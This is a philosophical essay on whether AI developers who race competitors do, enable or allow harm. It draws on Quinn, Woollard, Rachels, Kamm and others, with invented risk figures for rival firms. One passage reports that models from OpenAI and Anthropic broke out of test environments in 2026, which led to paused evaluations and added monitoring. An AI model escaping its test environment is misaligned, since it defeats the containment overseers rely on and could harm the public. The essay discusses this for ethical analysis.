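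Her objection matters for AI because what passes between companies is mostly information, money and reasons to hurry. Barry and Øverland offer their account only for simple physical cases, and the harm in the cart cases never has to pass through another person who could have refused to cause it. If an unbroken sequence of positive facts were always enough for doing harm, a chemistry teacher would have a part in doing harm whenever a former pupil poisoned someone. Lawyers often treat another person's free and informed decision as breaking the chain of causation, and something similar seems right here. If a company supplies a method to a rival and the rival uses it to cause harm, the company contributes to the harm, but the rival does it.

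### What people say about carts

Barry and Øverland wanted to know whether ordinary people recognise the third category too. With Lindauer, they ran three online experiments in 2014, each with 240 participants from the United States, and reported them in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*. Each participant read one of eight short stories about John, Tom and a cart, so 30 people read each story. In half of the stories, John knew that Tom would be hurt and could easily have prevented it. In the others, he didn't know and couldn't have been expected to.

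The first group of participants had to classify the story as doing harm or allowing harm. The second group could also choose enabling harm. The third group rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

| What John does | Did he know? | Chose "allowing" (two options) | Chose "enabling" (three options) | Should compensate (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart | Yes | 17% | 13% | 6.17 |
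| | No | 43% | 53% | 4.87 |
| Fails to stop a rolling cart | Yes | 90% | 20% | 4.27 |
| | No | 93% | 17% | 2.63 |
| Puts down a rock that blocks Tom's escape | Yes | 40% | 53% | 6.00 |
| | No | 60% | 77% | 2.60 |
| Takes away a rock that would have stopped the cart | Yes | 37% | 37% | 5.87 |
| | No | 80% | 63% | 2.50 |

When people could choose only between "doing" and "allowing", they were less sure about the two stories in which John moves a rock than about those in which he pushes the cart or stands by. When Barry and colleagues added "enabling" as a third option, it became the most common answer to all the rock stories. They concluded that philosophers should adopt the three-way distinction.

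The support for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. When John knowingly took away the rock, 11 participants chose "enabling," 10 chose "doing" and 9 chose "allowing." A bigger problem is that a majority also chose "enabling" when John pushed the cart without knowing that Tom was there, which is a clear case of doing harm. Some participants may have used "enabling" as a gentler term for doing harm when the person wasn't to blame.

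The compensation ratings are more informative. When John knew what would happen, people thought he owed almost as much compensation for removing the rock as for pushing the cart, and much less for standing by. When he didn't know, they judged removing the rock no worse than standing by. A safety-motivated developer has publicly warned of the danger, so it can't claim ignorance. But its situation is also quite different from that of the John who knew. He was certain that Tom would be hurt and could have refrained without giving anything up, whereas Firm A thinks that a catastrophe is possible and that refraining would make one more likely.

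### Methods, models and people

A company most directly makes a rival more dangerous by giving it something useful. It may publish a technique, release a model for anyone to download, or lose an employee who knows how the work is done. The rival then uses what it has learned to build a more powerful system, which causes the harm.

All of this is common in AI. Google researchers published the transformer, the design underlying today's chatbots, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Huamani notes that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021. Neither Google nor OpenAI chose to create a competitor, but each had developed knowledge or people that the competitor needed.

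Publishing a method or releasing a model counts as enabling, because the company supplies a means and someone else decides how to use it. If Firm A had been keeping its method secret, McMahan's test seems to count publication as merely allowing harm, because the secrecy was a barrier that Firm A provided and had to maintain. But the secrecy was protecting people from something Firm A had itself invented. If Firm B had no dangerous project until it read the paper, Firm A is closer to the hangman who owns his trap door, and McMahan's test goes wrong for the same reason.

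Staff who leave are a different case, because a company can't own what its employees know. A person who takes that knowledge to a less careful firm enables any harm that follows. The old employer trained that person, but failing to keep them is at most a way of allowing harm. Theft falls somewhere in between. A company whose model is stolen didn't hand it over, but it built the model and then guarded it badly, which is worse than failing to guard a danger that already existed.

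Whether harm counts as allowed or enabled can determine whether building is better than abstaining. In the reduced-risk case, Firm A causes 10 points of risk and Firm B causes 7. Suppose that 4 of Firm B's points exist only because it uses Firm A's methods, and that harm Firm A does counts 1.25 times as much as harm it allows. If those 4 points count as allowed, building scores 10 × 1.25 + 7 = 19.5, which is better (lower) than the 20 for abstaining. If they count as enabled, with an intermediate weight of 1.15, building scores 12.5 + 4 × 1.15 + 3 = 20.1, and abstaining is better. The numbers are invented and the margins are small, but the example shows that Firm A can't decide by looking only at the risk in its own row.

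There is also some support for giving enabling harm its own moral weight. *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (2015) argues that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it, partly on the basis of examples in which people reasonably rely on an obstacle staying in place.

### Releases that hurry rivals

Firm A can also make Firm B more dangerous without giving it anything. Firm A launches an impressive model. Firm B's customers and investors ask why the firm has nothing as good, and its managers respond by shortening their tests or launching sooner. A fault that three more months of testing would have caught then reaches the public.

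AI companies do change their plans in response to competitors' releases. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", and in February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sam Altman responded on X that OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

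These cases are evidence about launch schedules, and only indirectly about danger. Google already had a similar chatbot that it had largely kept from the public, so ChatGPT may have changed when people could use such a system more than when Google could build one. We also don't know how much testing, if any, either company gave up. The larger worry is that earlier launches bring in money that funds the next generation of models sooner. We can't estimate the size of that effect from a few changed launch dates.

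Anthropic took this worry seriously at first. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It also said it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up the field. Anthropic has since become one of the companies whose releases competitors have to respond to.

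Hurrying a rival does not seem to be a way of doing harm. If a shop cuts its prices and the shop next door responds by spending less on fire safety, we don't say that the first shop killed the people who die when the second burns down. Similarly, Firm A's release gives Firm B a motive to hurry but leaves it free to resist. If Firm A knows that Firm B is holding back only because nobody is ahead of it, there is a case for calling the release enabling, since Firm B's caution was the barrier and Firm A knowingly eroded it. Otherwise "enabling" seems too strong a word, though Firm A should still count the effect on Firm B as a reason against the release.

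Safety-motivated developers can't entirely dismiss this effect, though, because they rely on the same mechanism. Amodei's Race to the Top works by influencing other companies' decisions. In the reduced-risk case, the entire three-point improvement comes from Firm B becoming more careful in response to Firm A. If Firm A takes credit for that, it must also accept some responsibility for leading other companies to rush.

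### Safety work and the doomed climber

Work that began as safety research can turn a strange and unreliable system into a product, because people will not pay much for a chatbot that insults them, ignores their instructions or explains how to make a bomb. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them concerned about the long-term risks of AI, developed an influential version of it in 2017, and OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT. Sales of the product pay for a more powerful model, and if that model eventually fails, the failure occurs in many more places.

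Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, a paper in the journal Philosophical Studies, turn a worry of this kind into an argument that safety work may be actively harmful. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks you for chalk. Chalk would help her to climb higher but wouldn't stop her falling eventually, so if you give it to her, she will die instead of breaking a few bones. You shouldn't give it to her. For AI, the argument runs as follows:

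1. A safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the results to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have reached by the first failure.
4. If you expect an act to make things go worse, you shouldn't do it.

Cappelen and colleagues present an argument that we shouldn't provide AI safety measures. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. If an AI system without safeguards would fail and kill 10,000 people, and safeguards only delay the failure until it kills 10 million, then the safeguards lead to 9.99 million more deaths. The argument doesn't apply to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't grow more dangerous over time.

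On the climber argument, safety work that only makes disasters rarer doesn't solve the problem, because rarer disasters come later and are therefore worse. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows, and Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it can. Safety measures depend on fallible people and institutions, and near-perfect safety demands increasing precision, whereas doing damage doesn't. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched, chance would sometimes put danger ahead, and the later that happened, the worse the results would be.

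A better reply is that the argument considers only how to make the first failure small, when we care about all of them. Cappelen and colleagues raise this problem themselves with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. Doing so makes the first attack fifteen times deadlier, but of course you should do it. They respond that AI differs because an early disaster might make later ones less likely, and because apparent safety might attract funding and bring the final disaster closer. That is possible, but withholding safety work helps only if a small accident persuades developers to stop. Huamani reports that when OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken out of test environments, both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and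 safeguards. Nobody died in those incidents, so they were far smaller than the failures in the argument, but they are not encouraging evidence that a minor accident would make developers stop.

The argument also leaves out the obvious option of getting the doomed climber down. A reader who shared the paper on LessWrong, in a post also titled *AI Safety*, objected that it overlooks halting development, the main safety measure that people like Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the danger of AI, argue for. If we can halt development, a failure is no longer certain and premise 1 is false. Cappelen and colleagues do list bans on some kinds of AI research among the policies their conclusion might support.

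Premise 4 is only about outcomes, and Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that some moral philosophers reject it as a general rule. If Firm A deliberately left out a safeguard so that its system would fail early, it would be doing harm to the 10,000 people whose deaths served as a lesson to the others. A constraint against doing harm would rule that out even if the lesson worked. Firm A could act consistently with both the premises and the constraint only by not building the system, so for a developer the climber argument is an argument against building it.

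Whether the ordinary safety work that makes a product sell counts as doing or enabling harm depends on who causes the harm. If Firm A's own system kills people, Firm A has done harm, and the work that made the system saleable was part of doing it. If a customer misuses the product, Firm A has enabled harm. An outside researcher who publishes a safety technique has at most enabled whatever a company later builds with it, and has also prevented some harm, perhaps a great deal.

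### One employee's share

A company acts through its employees, most of whom never decide whether to train or release a model. McMahan's burning building case offers one way to think about them. If a second firefighter moves the net to catch five people, this seems no different from the first firefighter moving it, which McMahan explains by saying that people can act as a team or on each other's behalf. It would be odd if being on a team could make conduct easier to justify but never harder. So an engineer who trains the system that causes a catastrophe has taken part in doing harm, while the accountant who pays the electricity bill has more plausibly enabled it.

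Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. According to Huamani, he wrote that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, and that some of the people developing AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. He denied that such warnings were a marketing stunt. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

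In an online discussion, another Anthropic employee defended staying at the company. This person works on capabilities, making the models more powerful, and believes the work on balance reduces the risk to humanity's survival. They also see around a 25% chance that it is a terrible mistake and immensely harmful to the world. They think the same work at other AI companies is probably quite bad for the world.

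That 25% is the chance that this person's work makes the world worse, not the chance of catastrophe, so the chance that the work makes the world better is at most 75%. If the harm in the bad case were more than three times the benefit in the good case, taking the job would do more harm than good in expectation, even ignoring the difference between doing and allowing harm. Someone who thinks doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it would need even better odds to justify taking the job.

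The employee also argues that taking such a job doesn't usually violate deontological rules, because most people at AI companies don't believe that their work does the harm its critics fear. Another participant replied that sincere belief doesn't remove responsibility, and that if you work hard for a company that turns out to be a scam, you owe something to the customers who lost their money. Both points have some force, and the cart experiments suggest that people judge an agent more gently when he couldn't have known. But someone who has already put the chance of a terrible mistake at one in four can't fully rely on that defence.

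Coxon, as Huamani reports, objects to the race itself and to the risk it imposes on other people, whether or not Anthropic makes the world safer overall. Another researcher may well have taken over his work, but he is no longer doing it himself. His leaving didn't remove whatever his three years of research had contributed to the existing models.

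## Why doing harm may need more justification than allowing it

If Firm A's own system kills people, Firm A has very probably done harm. The fact that it did the harm, rather than allowed it, counts against the firm only if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm, and many philosophers think it isn't. Their best-known argument comes from a short article in a medical journal.

### The cousin in the bath

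The American philosopher James Rachels addressed *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975) to doctors. In December 1973 the American Medical Association had condemned mercy killing but accepted that doctors may stop extraordinary treatment of a patient who is about to die. Rachels thought this policy relied on a distinction with no moral importance in itself, and he used an example of two imaginary men to argue this.

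Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies. He sneaks into the bathroom and drowns the boy. Jones would gain in the same way and sneaks in with the same plan, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push the boy's head back under if necessary, but the boy drowns without Jones touching him.

Smith killed the child and Jones let him die. Rachels thought nobody would call Jones the better man or accept the defense that he "only" let the boy die. Since the cases are otherwise the same, he concluded that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter morally. He suggested that it seems to matter because most killings we read about are murders, while most people we hear of letting someone die are humane doctors. If he is right, Firm A's row in the invented table deserves no special weight, and only the total matters.

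The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several replies. Scott Hill denies that the cases are alike, because Jones could choose between killing the boy and letting him die, whereas Smith had no chance merely to let him die. Hill adds a third man, who finds the boy already drowning and kills him anyway. This seems worse than what either Smith or Jones did, and Hill thinks the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. (Another explanation is that a man who kills when waiting would do must enjoy it.)

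Frances Kamm imagines that the boy could still be revived, but only by killing the man responsible for his death. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Someone can share that reaction while finding the two men equally vile.

Kagan also rejects the doctrine, but he thinks Rachels's conclusion wouldn't follow even if Smith and Jones were equally bad. To generalize from one pair of cases, Rachels needs what Kagan calls the Additive Assumption, that the moral status of an act is the sum of the separate contributions of its features. But someone might construct another pair, matched just as carefully, in which killing seems far worse. The same inference would then prove that killing is worse in general, which contradicts Rachels's conclusion. Kagan also asks why the features should add up rather than, say, multiply. When the motive is to profit from a child's death, the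 act may be so bad already that killing is no worse than letting die, while the difference may matter a great deal when the motive is decent.

### Harder to justify, more blameworthy, or worse

People who say that doing harm is "worse" than allowing it may mean that it needs a stronger justification, deserves more blame, or makes the world go worse. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended only the claim about justification. In his example, police need less justification than ordinary citizens to override your right to privacy at home. Yet when police break in without justification, their conduct is, if anything, worse than an ordinary burglar's. So how much justification an act needs doesn't determine how much blame it deserves when unjustified, and Quinn thought blame depended much more on motive and expected harm.

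Neither Smith nor Jones has any justification, so comparing them can't show how much each would need. That requires a case where the agent has a good reason. *If This Is My Body* (Woollard, 2013) gives one, a variant of the mountain rescuer's story in which the driver, Bob, has no injured passengers but will die of a snakebite unless he gets to hospital at once. Most people think Bob may drive past Victor, who is trapped in the boulder's path, but may not push the boulder onto him to clear the road, even though Bob's life is at stake in both cases.

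Philippa Foot gives an everyday example, which Woollard quotes in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*. We don't think someone who buys a winter coat instead of donating to Oxfam is as bad as someone who murders for the price of the coat. Woollard argues that anyone who denies the doctrine must give up much of ordinary morality and accept either that we may kill to protect our personal projects or that we must constantly sacrifice those projects to save strangers.

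The claim that doing harm makes the outcome worse wouldn't help an objector to Firm A. In the invented cases, a company causes every catastrophe. If killings make the world worse, Firm A has reason to minimize them, whoever commits them, so it must consider the total again. The weight *w* in the earlier rough model therefore has to measure how strong Firm A's justification must be, not how bad the catastrophe is. The objector doesn't need the claim about blame either. Firm A might act without sufficient justification and still deserve less blame than Firm B, because it meant well.

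The claim that doing harm needs more justification than allowing it is puzzling. Jeff McMahan, in a passage quoted on the web page *doing and allowing*, considers a choice between killing one person to save two and allowing the two to die. He finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than all the good in a human life.

Kamm gives a reason not to dismiss the distinction between doing and allowing harm. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could turn it onto a side track where five others are standing. If doing harm were no worse than allowing it, either choice would be permissible, but it seems obvious that she must not turn the trolley. The equal-risk case is similar because Firm A replaces some of Firm B's risk with the same amount of its own. But the five people on the side track are safe unless the bystander turns the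 trolley, whereas the people Firm A endangers were already in danger.

### Whose body it is

Foot explained the doctrine by distinguishing negative rights against interference from positive rights to aid. She held that overriding a negative right usually takes more justification, and Quinn tried to explain why.

Suppose a man is trapped on a road, and people on the far side will die unless someone drives over him to reach them. If morality is neutral between killing and letting die, the driver may run him over when the others stand to gain more than he stands to lose, and must stop when he stands to lose more. The man's refusal makes no difference in either case. Quinn concluded that such a morality treats the man's body as the property of the human community, because his body is his own only if his say over it can override other people's greater needs.

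Quinn's right is against unwanted harm, because forbidding harm that a man consents to would be an odd way to protect his authority over his body.

Frances Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn had shown only that people need some special protection, not that negative rights should provide it. We could give the upper half of the body priority over the lower half, or children's rights priority over adults', and people would still have a say that overrode others' needs in some cases. Quinn argued that giving positive rights priority would be incoherent, but that doesn't rule out all these alternatives.

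Woollard's answer is that something belongs to a person only if its owner has protection against two kinds of intrusion:

- *Causal imposition* occurs when a chain of substantial facts, in her earlier sense, leads from one person's behaviour to an effect on another person's body or belongings. The driver who hits a pedestrian imposes on him in this way.
- *Normative imposition* occurs when morality requires a person to put their own body or belongings to use for someone else's sake. A rule that the driver must swerve into a tree to save a pedestrian from some other danger would impose on the driver.

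Ownership requires protection from both causal and normative imposition. A car isn't really yours if anyone may dent or dismantle it whenever that serves the general good, or if you have to lend it out whenever someone else needs it more. But it can be yours even though nobody has to keep it in good condition for you. Likewise, you keep your authority over your body when a sudden rainstorm soaks you and the person beside you doesn't share a spare umbrella. The doctrine provides both protections, since its constraint on doing harm guards people from causal imposition and its permission to allow harm guards them from normative imposition. Howard-Snyder's division of the body would not protect you from causal imposition, because it would leave anyone free to break your legs.

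An opponent may ask why we should care about belonging in this sense, when there could be a similar relationship that is neutral between doing and allowing harm. Woollard replies that the neutral version doesn't properly recognise our relationship to our own bodies. This won't persuade someone who thinks that sufficiently great needs give others a claim on our bodies, though they will have to accept that others could have a claim on their own kidneys.

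The argument also leaves open how strong the protection is. Woollard accepts that you may have to drive a stranger with a heart attack to hospital even if it seriously damages your car, and that people may speak without worrying about the vibrations in your eardrums. But she insists that a person's authority can't disappear whenever something important is at stake, and that Bob may not kill Victor even to save his own life. This supports a value of *w* well above 1 for killing but doesn't give a figure, and the answer in the reduced-risk case depends on whether *w* is above 1.3.

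If Firm A's system kills people, it has imposed on each of them in Woollard's causal sense, unless the harm came about through someone else's independent choice. If Firm A stays out and Firm B's system kills them, Firm A hasn't imposed on anyone. The other half of the doctrine permits Firm A to stay out, but Firm A would rather build.

### Responsibility for one's own conduct

Samuel Scheffler defends the distinction between doing and allowing harm in a 2004 paper that the encyclopedia calls difficult to interpret. He starts from the fact that we hold ourselves and one another to moral requirements. To do that, a person has to see herself as in charge of regulating her own conduct according to reasons. Regulating her conduct is something she has to do and can't merely let happen. So anyone who accepts moral requirements already attaches special importance to what she does.

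Scheffler then argues that moral requirements themselves must reflect this. If morality told us only to make the best use of our opportunities to affect the world, we would have to treat ourselves and other people as instruments for producing good outcomes, and judge conduct by whether it produced the best one available. But we blame people when they deserve it, even if blaming them would do no good. Scheffler thinks a morality that asked people to hold each other responsible while seeing themselves purely as instruments would be unstable.

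The first step has a difficulty. Deciding whether to throw a life preserver is also a decision about one's own conduct, and Jones was regulating his conduct when he chose to let his cousin drown. Jonathan Bennett similarly objected to thinking of allowing harm as leaving nature to take its course, since "I could have prevented it, but I did not" is nothing like "I had nothing to do with it". Scheffler's argument may show that people are specially responsible for how they use their agency, but that responsibility would cover some of what they allow as well as what they do. He also concludes only that responsible agents need "some distinction of this kind", without saying where to draw it or how much weight it should have.

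Even so, he identifies an uncomfortable implication of the risk-reduction argument. A company that considers only the total risk gives a catastrophe it causes no more weight than one its competitor causes.

### How hard the harm was to avoid

Bennett gives a rival explanation of why killing seems worse than letting die. On his account, an agent does harm when most of the things she could have done would not have led to it, so the harm is usually easy to avoid. An agent who allows harm could usually have prevented it only by doing one of a few particular things, which may have been burdensome. People plausibly behave worse when they cause a harm they could easily have avoided, and Bennett thinks we have mistaken this for a moral difference between doing and allowing. When the two are equally hard to avoid and everything else is equal, he sees no moral difference.

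Bob's dilemma is a problem for this view, because Bob will die if he spares Victor in both versions, yet most people judge the versions differently. Quinn's dust and motion detector cases also test it. In the dust case, Quinn thinks Henry may keep still to save five other people, even though the settling dust will set off the explosion that kills Bill. In the motion detector case, where moving would set off the explosion, Quinn thinks Henry may not move, even to save five. Bennett can only reply that these reactions are habits formed in ordinary life, where killing and letting die aren't equally hard to avoid.

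For Firm A, Bennett's view would be convenient. In the reduced-risk case it can avoid its own 10 points of risk by staying out and remove 13 of Firm B's by going in. It controls both with the same decision, so difficulty doesn't obviously favour either, and the company is left comparing totals. (If staying out would also mean giving up a fortune, Bennett might even count that in favour of going in.)

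### How far to trust the intuitions

Both sides rely heavily on reactions to stories, which there is some reason to distrust. In one experiment, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between treatment plans for a disease that was expected to kill 600. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group could accept 400 certain deaths or take a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, although it was the same plan.

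Kahneman and Tversky explained that people mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size. Some philosophers have used this to question whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. Killing someone looks like a loss and failing to save them looks like a missed gain, so our sense that killing is worse might come from how we describe outcomes.

Kamm replies with a story in which everyone faces a loss. Poisonous snakes are about to overrun a town, and a driver is taking five healthy people to hospital for anti-venom. She can get there in time only by driving over a sixth healthy person who is blocking the road. All six would lose lives they now have, but it still seems wrong to run the one over. Kamm adds that the right baseline is what would happen if the agent didn't intervene, however the case is worded. She makes an exception for cases of overdetermination, in which a harm has more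 than one sufficient cause. Firm A's situation comes close to this exception, because Firm B might have caused the same catastrophe. Camilla Colombo goes further, arguing that Kamm's baseline already assumes a particular account of doing and allowing. She also argues that intuitions about the distinction are reliable in standard cases but less so in unusual or underdescribed ones. An AI catastrophe is both unusual and underdescribed, so by her argument our intuitions about it are less reliable.

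*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found that positive or negative wording shifted moral judgements by half a standard deviation on average. After correction for journals' tendency to publish striking results, the average shift fell to 0.22 standard deviations, a small effect. Wording can shift people's judgements, but these figures don't suggest that it creates them.

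Other psychologists have tested the distinction more directly by studying omission bias, the tendency to judge harm by omission less severely than harm by action. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) tested 313 participants in a repeat of a classic 1991 experiment and found the effect again. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, participants rated the omission as less wrong than the action for eleven of twelve kinds of offence. For euthanasia, they proposed about 15 months in prison for the person who acted and 10 for the person who didn't.

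*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), the most recent meta-analysis of omission bias, combines 21 samples and estimates an effect of 0.45 standard deviations. The confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.77, so the effect could be slight or fairly large. Yeung's earlier analysis of the same number of samples, in *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, gave estimates of 0.80 and 0.74, which suggests that the size depends a good deal on the statistical method.

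In the later meta-analysis, the omission effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for people's decisions. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?*, a laboratory experiment on generosity, found no omission effect in what people chose to do. Neither result is a problem for Quinn's doctrine, but neither gives it much support. The doctrine concerns how strong a reason someone needs to do or allow harm, and participants who rate how wrong or blameworthy an act was are mostly answering a different question.

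Calling the tendency to excuse omissions a "bias" implies that it is a mistake. In some cases it probably is, as when parents refuse a vaccine that carries a tiny risk and protects their child from a common and dangerous illness. But the tendency could also be a rough version of a sound principle, and experiments on the tendency alone cannot show which it is.

Fiery Cushman and colleagues found that moral judgements affect what people classify as doing or allowing, which is a bigger problem for the doctrine. If people call an act "doing" partly because they already think it wrong, their agreement that doing harm is harder to justify is partly circular. Cushman and colleagues don't see a special problem here, since moral judgements also affect people's ideas of causation and intention, and nobody concludes from this that causation isn't real. Still, the finding is a reason to use examples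 like Bob and the boulder, where it is clear whether someone does or allows harm before anyone asks what is permissible.

*Intuitive deontology?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 139 studies, gives little support to another sceptical argument, that constraints are gut reactions that would disappear if people thought harder. It found that intuition favoured rule-following over maximising the good only slightly, with an odds ratio of 1.18, where 1 would mean no effect.

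### When the harm is extinction

Woollard and Quinn made their arguments for cases in which one person dies and others go on living. But a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill Firm A's staff, investors and chief executive too.

The argument from ownership seems to hold for each person now alive, even though the builder shares the danger. A pilot who crashes a full plane kills the passengers even though he dies with them, and his willingness to risk his own body gives him no authority over theirs. If Woollard is right that Bob may not crush Victor to save himself, fear of dying at a competitor's hands is not enough to justify killing others either. The builder's shared danger suggests a less bad motive than Smith's, but on Quinn's view that affects blame and doesn't change the need for justification.

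The permission to allow harm is weaker when the harm is extinction. Bob may drive past Victor because Bob would die if he stopped. Someone who could prevent extinction and refuses will die too, so they can't excuse themselves by pointing to the sacrifice unless it would be worse than death. Asking them to help is also partly for their own sake. Letting humanity die out therefore needs far more justification than letting a stranger die, which narrows the gap between building and abstaining in a way that favours Firm A.

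A catastrophe can't intrude on what belongs to people who would otherwise have been born, because they have no bodies yet. If their absence is a loss, the ownership argument gives no reason to count it more heavily when Firm A causes it than when Firm B does. If the lost future is *f* times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, and the extra weight *w* applies only to those deaths, then in the reduced-risk case abstaining scores 20(1 + *f*) and building scores 10(*w* + *f*) + 7(1 + *f*). Building is therefore worse only if *w* is above 1.3 + 0.3*f*. This threshold is 1.3, as before, if the lost future has no weight, 2.2 if it is three times as bad as the present deaths, and 31.3 if it is a hundred times as bad. In the equal-risk case the future cancels out, and building is worse for any *w* above 1.

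Scheffler's argument doesn't have this gap. It starts from the agent's responsibility for her own conduct, so it could cover preventing all future generations as well as killing the present one. It also doesn't matter that nobody would be left to blame the builder, because the requirement applies while she is deciding. But a defender who relies on Scheffler to extend *w* to the whole loss still needs another argument to show that *w* is above 1.3.

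## The reply that someone else would build it anyway

Developers accused of endangering everyone often reply that if they stopped, a competitor would build the same thing. Arms dealers give the same answer, and sometimes it is true. Philosophers discuss this as replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing if the agent had refused. The reply could help Firm A in two ways. It might show that Firm A isn't really doing harm, because the harm would have happened anyway. Or it might show that, although Firm A does harm, its refusal would help nobody.

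### Killers with substitutes

Frances Howard-Snyder's examples count against the first idea. In one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, an SS officer called Franz tortures a prisoner to death. Torture is routine in the Gestapo, and if Franz had stayed home sick, his friend Hans would have tortured the same man in the same way at the same time. The man would have died without Franz, yet Franz clearly killed him. Howard-Snyder adds that Hans's readiness to step in doesn't make what Franz did any less wrong.

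In the other example, an assassin called Sassan is about to shoot Victor. A second assassin, Baxter, watches from across the street and will shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Sassan knows this and realizes he could shoot Baxter instead, but he shoots Victor, who dies instantly. Bennett's account distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by where most of the agent's options lead. Most of Sassan's options end with Victor dead, so Bennett seems committed to saying that Sassan merely let Victor die.

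Bennett replied that Sassan at least brought it about that Victor died at that moment, since Baxter would have needed a little longer. Howard-Snyder then gave Baxter a better position or a faster gun, so that Victor dies at the same time either way. Someone might still say that Sassan brought it about that Victor died by Sassan's hand rather than Baxter's, but that assumes Sassan killed Victor, which is what the account was supposed to establish. Pointing to the particular bullet doesn't help either, because Baxter could have a switch that makes Sassan's own gun go off. Sassan has still killed Victor, no matter how perfect a substitute Baxter is.

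So if Firm A's system causes a catastrophe, Firm A can't reclassify what it did by pointing to Firm B.

Firm B is also a much less reliable substitute than Hans, who would certainly have tortured the prisoner. If the two firms' risks are unrelated, then in four cases out of five the people killed by Firm A's system would have lived if Firm A had not built it, even though Firm B would still have built its own.

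This matters for a more sophisticated defence, which draws on Frances Kamm. She argues that letting someone die can be easier to justify than killing, partly because the victim loses only life he would have had through the agent's help. Some killings share this feature, and she thinks such killings can be morally equivalent to letting die. Sassan's killing of Victor may be one of them, at least in this respect, because Victor could have survived only if Sassan had dealt with Baxter. It is still unjustified, because Sassan has no good reason to kill Victor. Firm A could make the same argument about the one case in five in which Firm B would have destroyed everyone. In the other four, people lose lives they would have had without Firm A's help.

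Firm A may object that nobody can tell beforehand which case will occur, and that each person faces a 20% risk either way. That is a fair point about risk, but it is a different defence from the claim that the harm would have happened anyway.

### What a substitute does change

If someone else would act in the agent's place, that changes how much difference the agent makes to the outcome, which is nearly all that matters to a consequentialist. If Hans really would have done exactly the same thing, the consequentialist has no objection to Franz's act in particular, but may still have many objections to his character and his employer.

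In the invented cases, Firm A adds 10 points of risk by building. Suppose it removes *d* points of Firm B's risk for each point it adds. The total risk is then 20 + 10 − 10*d*. In the equal-risk case, *d* is 1, so the total stays at 20. In the reduced-risk case, *d* is 1.3, because Firm A adds 10 points and removes 13.

With the earlier weight *w* on harm that Firm A causes, building scores 10*w* + 20 − 10*d* and abstaining scores 20, so building is better only if *d* is greater than *w*. Someone who says "they would have built it anyway" is usually claiming at most that *d* equals 1, which is the equal-risk case. Anyone who gives doing harm even a little extra weight needs a stronger claim, that Firm A's entry removes more than *w* times as much danger as it adds. Even that may not be enough if a constraint forbids Firm A to impose the risk at all.

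### George's job offer

The British philosopher Bernard Williams published the best-known example of a replaceable worker in 1973. George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health and small children, and he can't find work. An older colleague offers him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples who will pursue the research more zealously.

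A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much wellbeing they produce, will tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams expected many readers to doubt that this is the right answer, and he objected that utilitarianism makes it look obvious. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments around which he has built his life. Utilitarianism treats it as one more preference to count, and requires him to drop it as soon as other people's plans mean that doing so would produce more wellbeing. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity.

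George's case supports the objection to Firm A less than it first seems to. The objection has to show that Firm A wrongs someone. Integrity explains why George may refuse the job, but it doesn't show that he would wrong anyone by accepting. It is a reason that concerns George himself, and it would apply even if the weapons' future victims begged him to take the job. Quinn's and Woollard's arguments suit the objection better because they concern the people who get hurt.

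### Beans and bullets

In 1975 another British philosopher, Jonathan Glover, published *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, a paper named after this excuse. In one of its examples, a hundred armed bandits raid a village at lunchtime. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch, and a hundred villagers go hungry. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each one instead takes a single bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred beans. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers have still lost their lunch.

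Glover concluded that small harms add up even when nobody can perceive them individually. This is relevant to the race between AI companies, where each launch may shorten a competitor's testing by an amount too small to detect, and every company can truthfully say its own launch hardly mattered.

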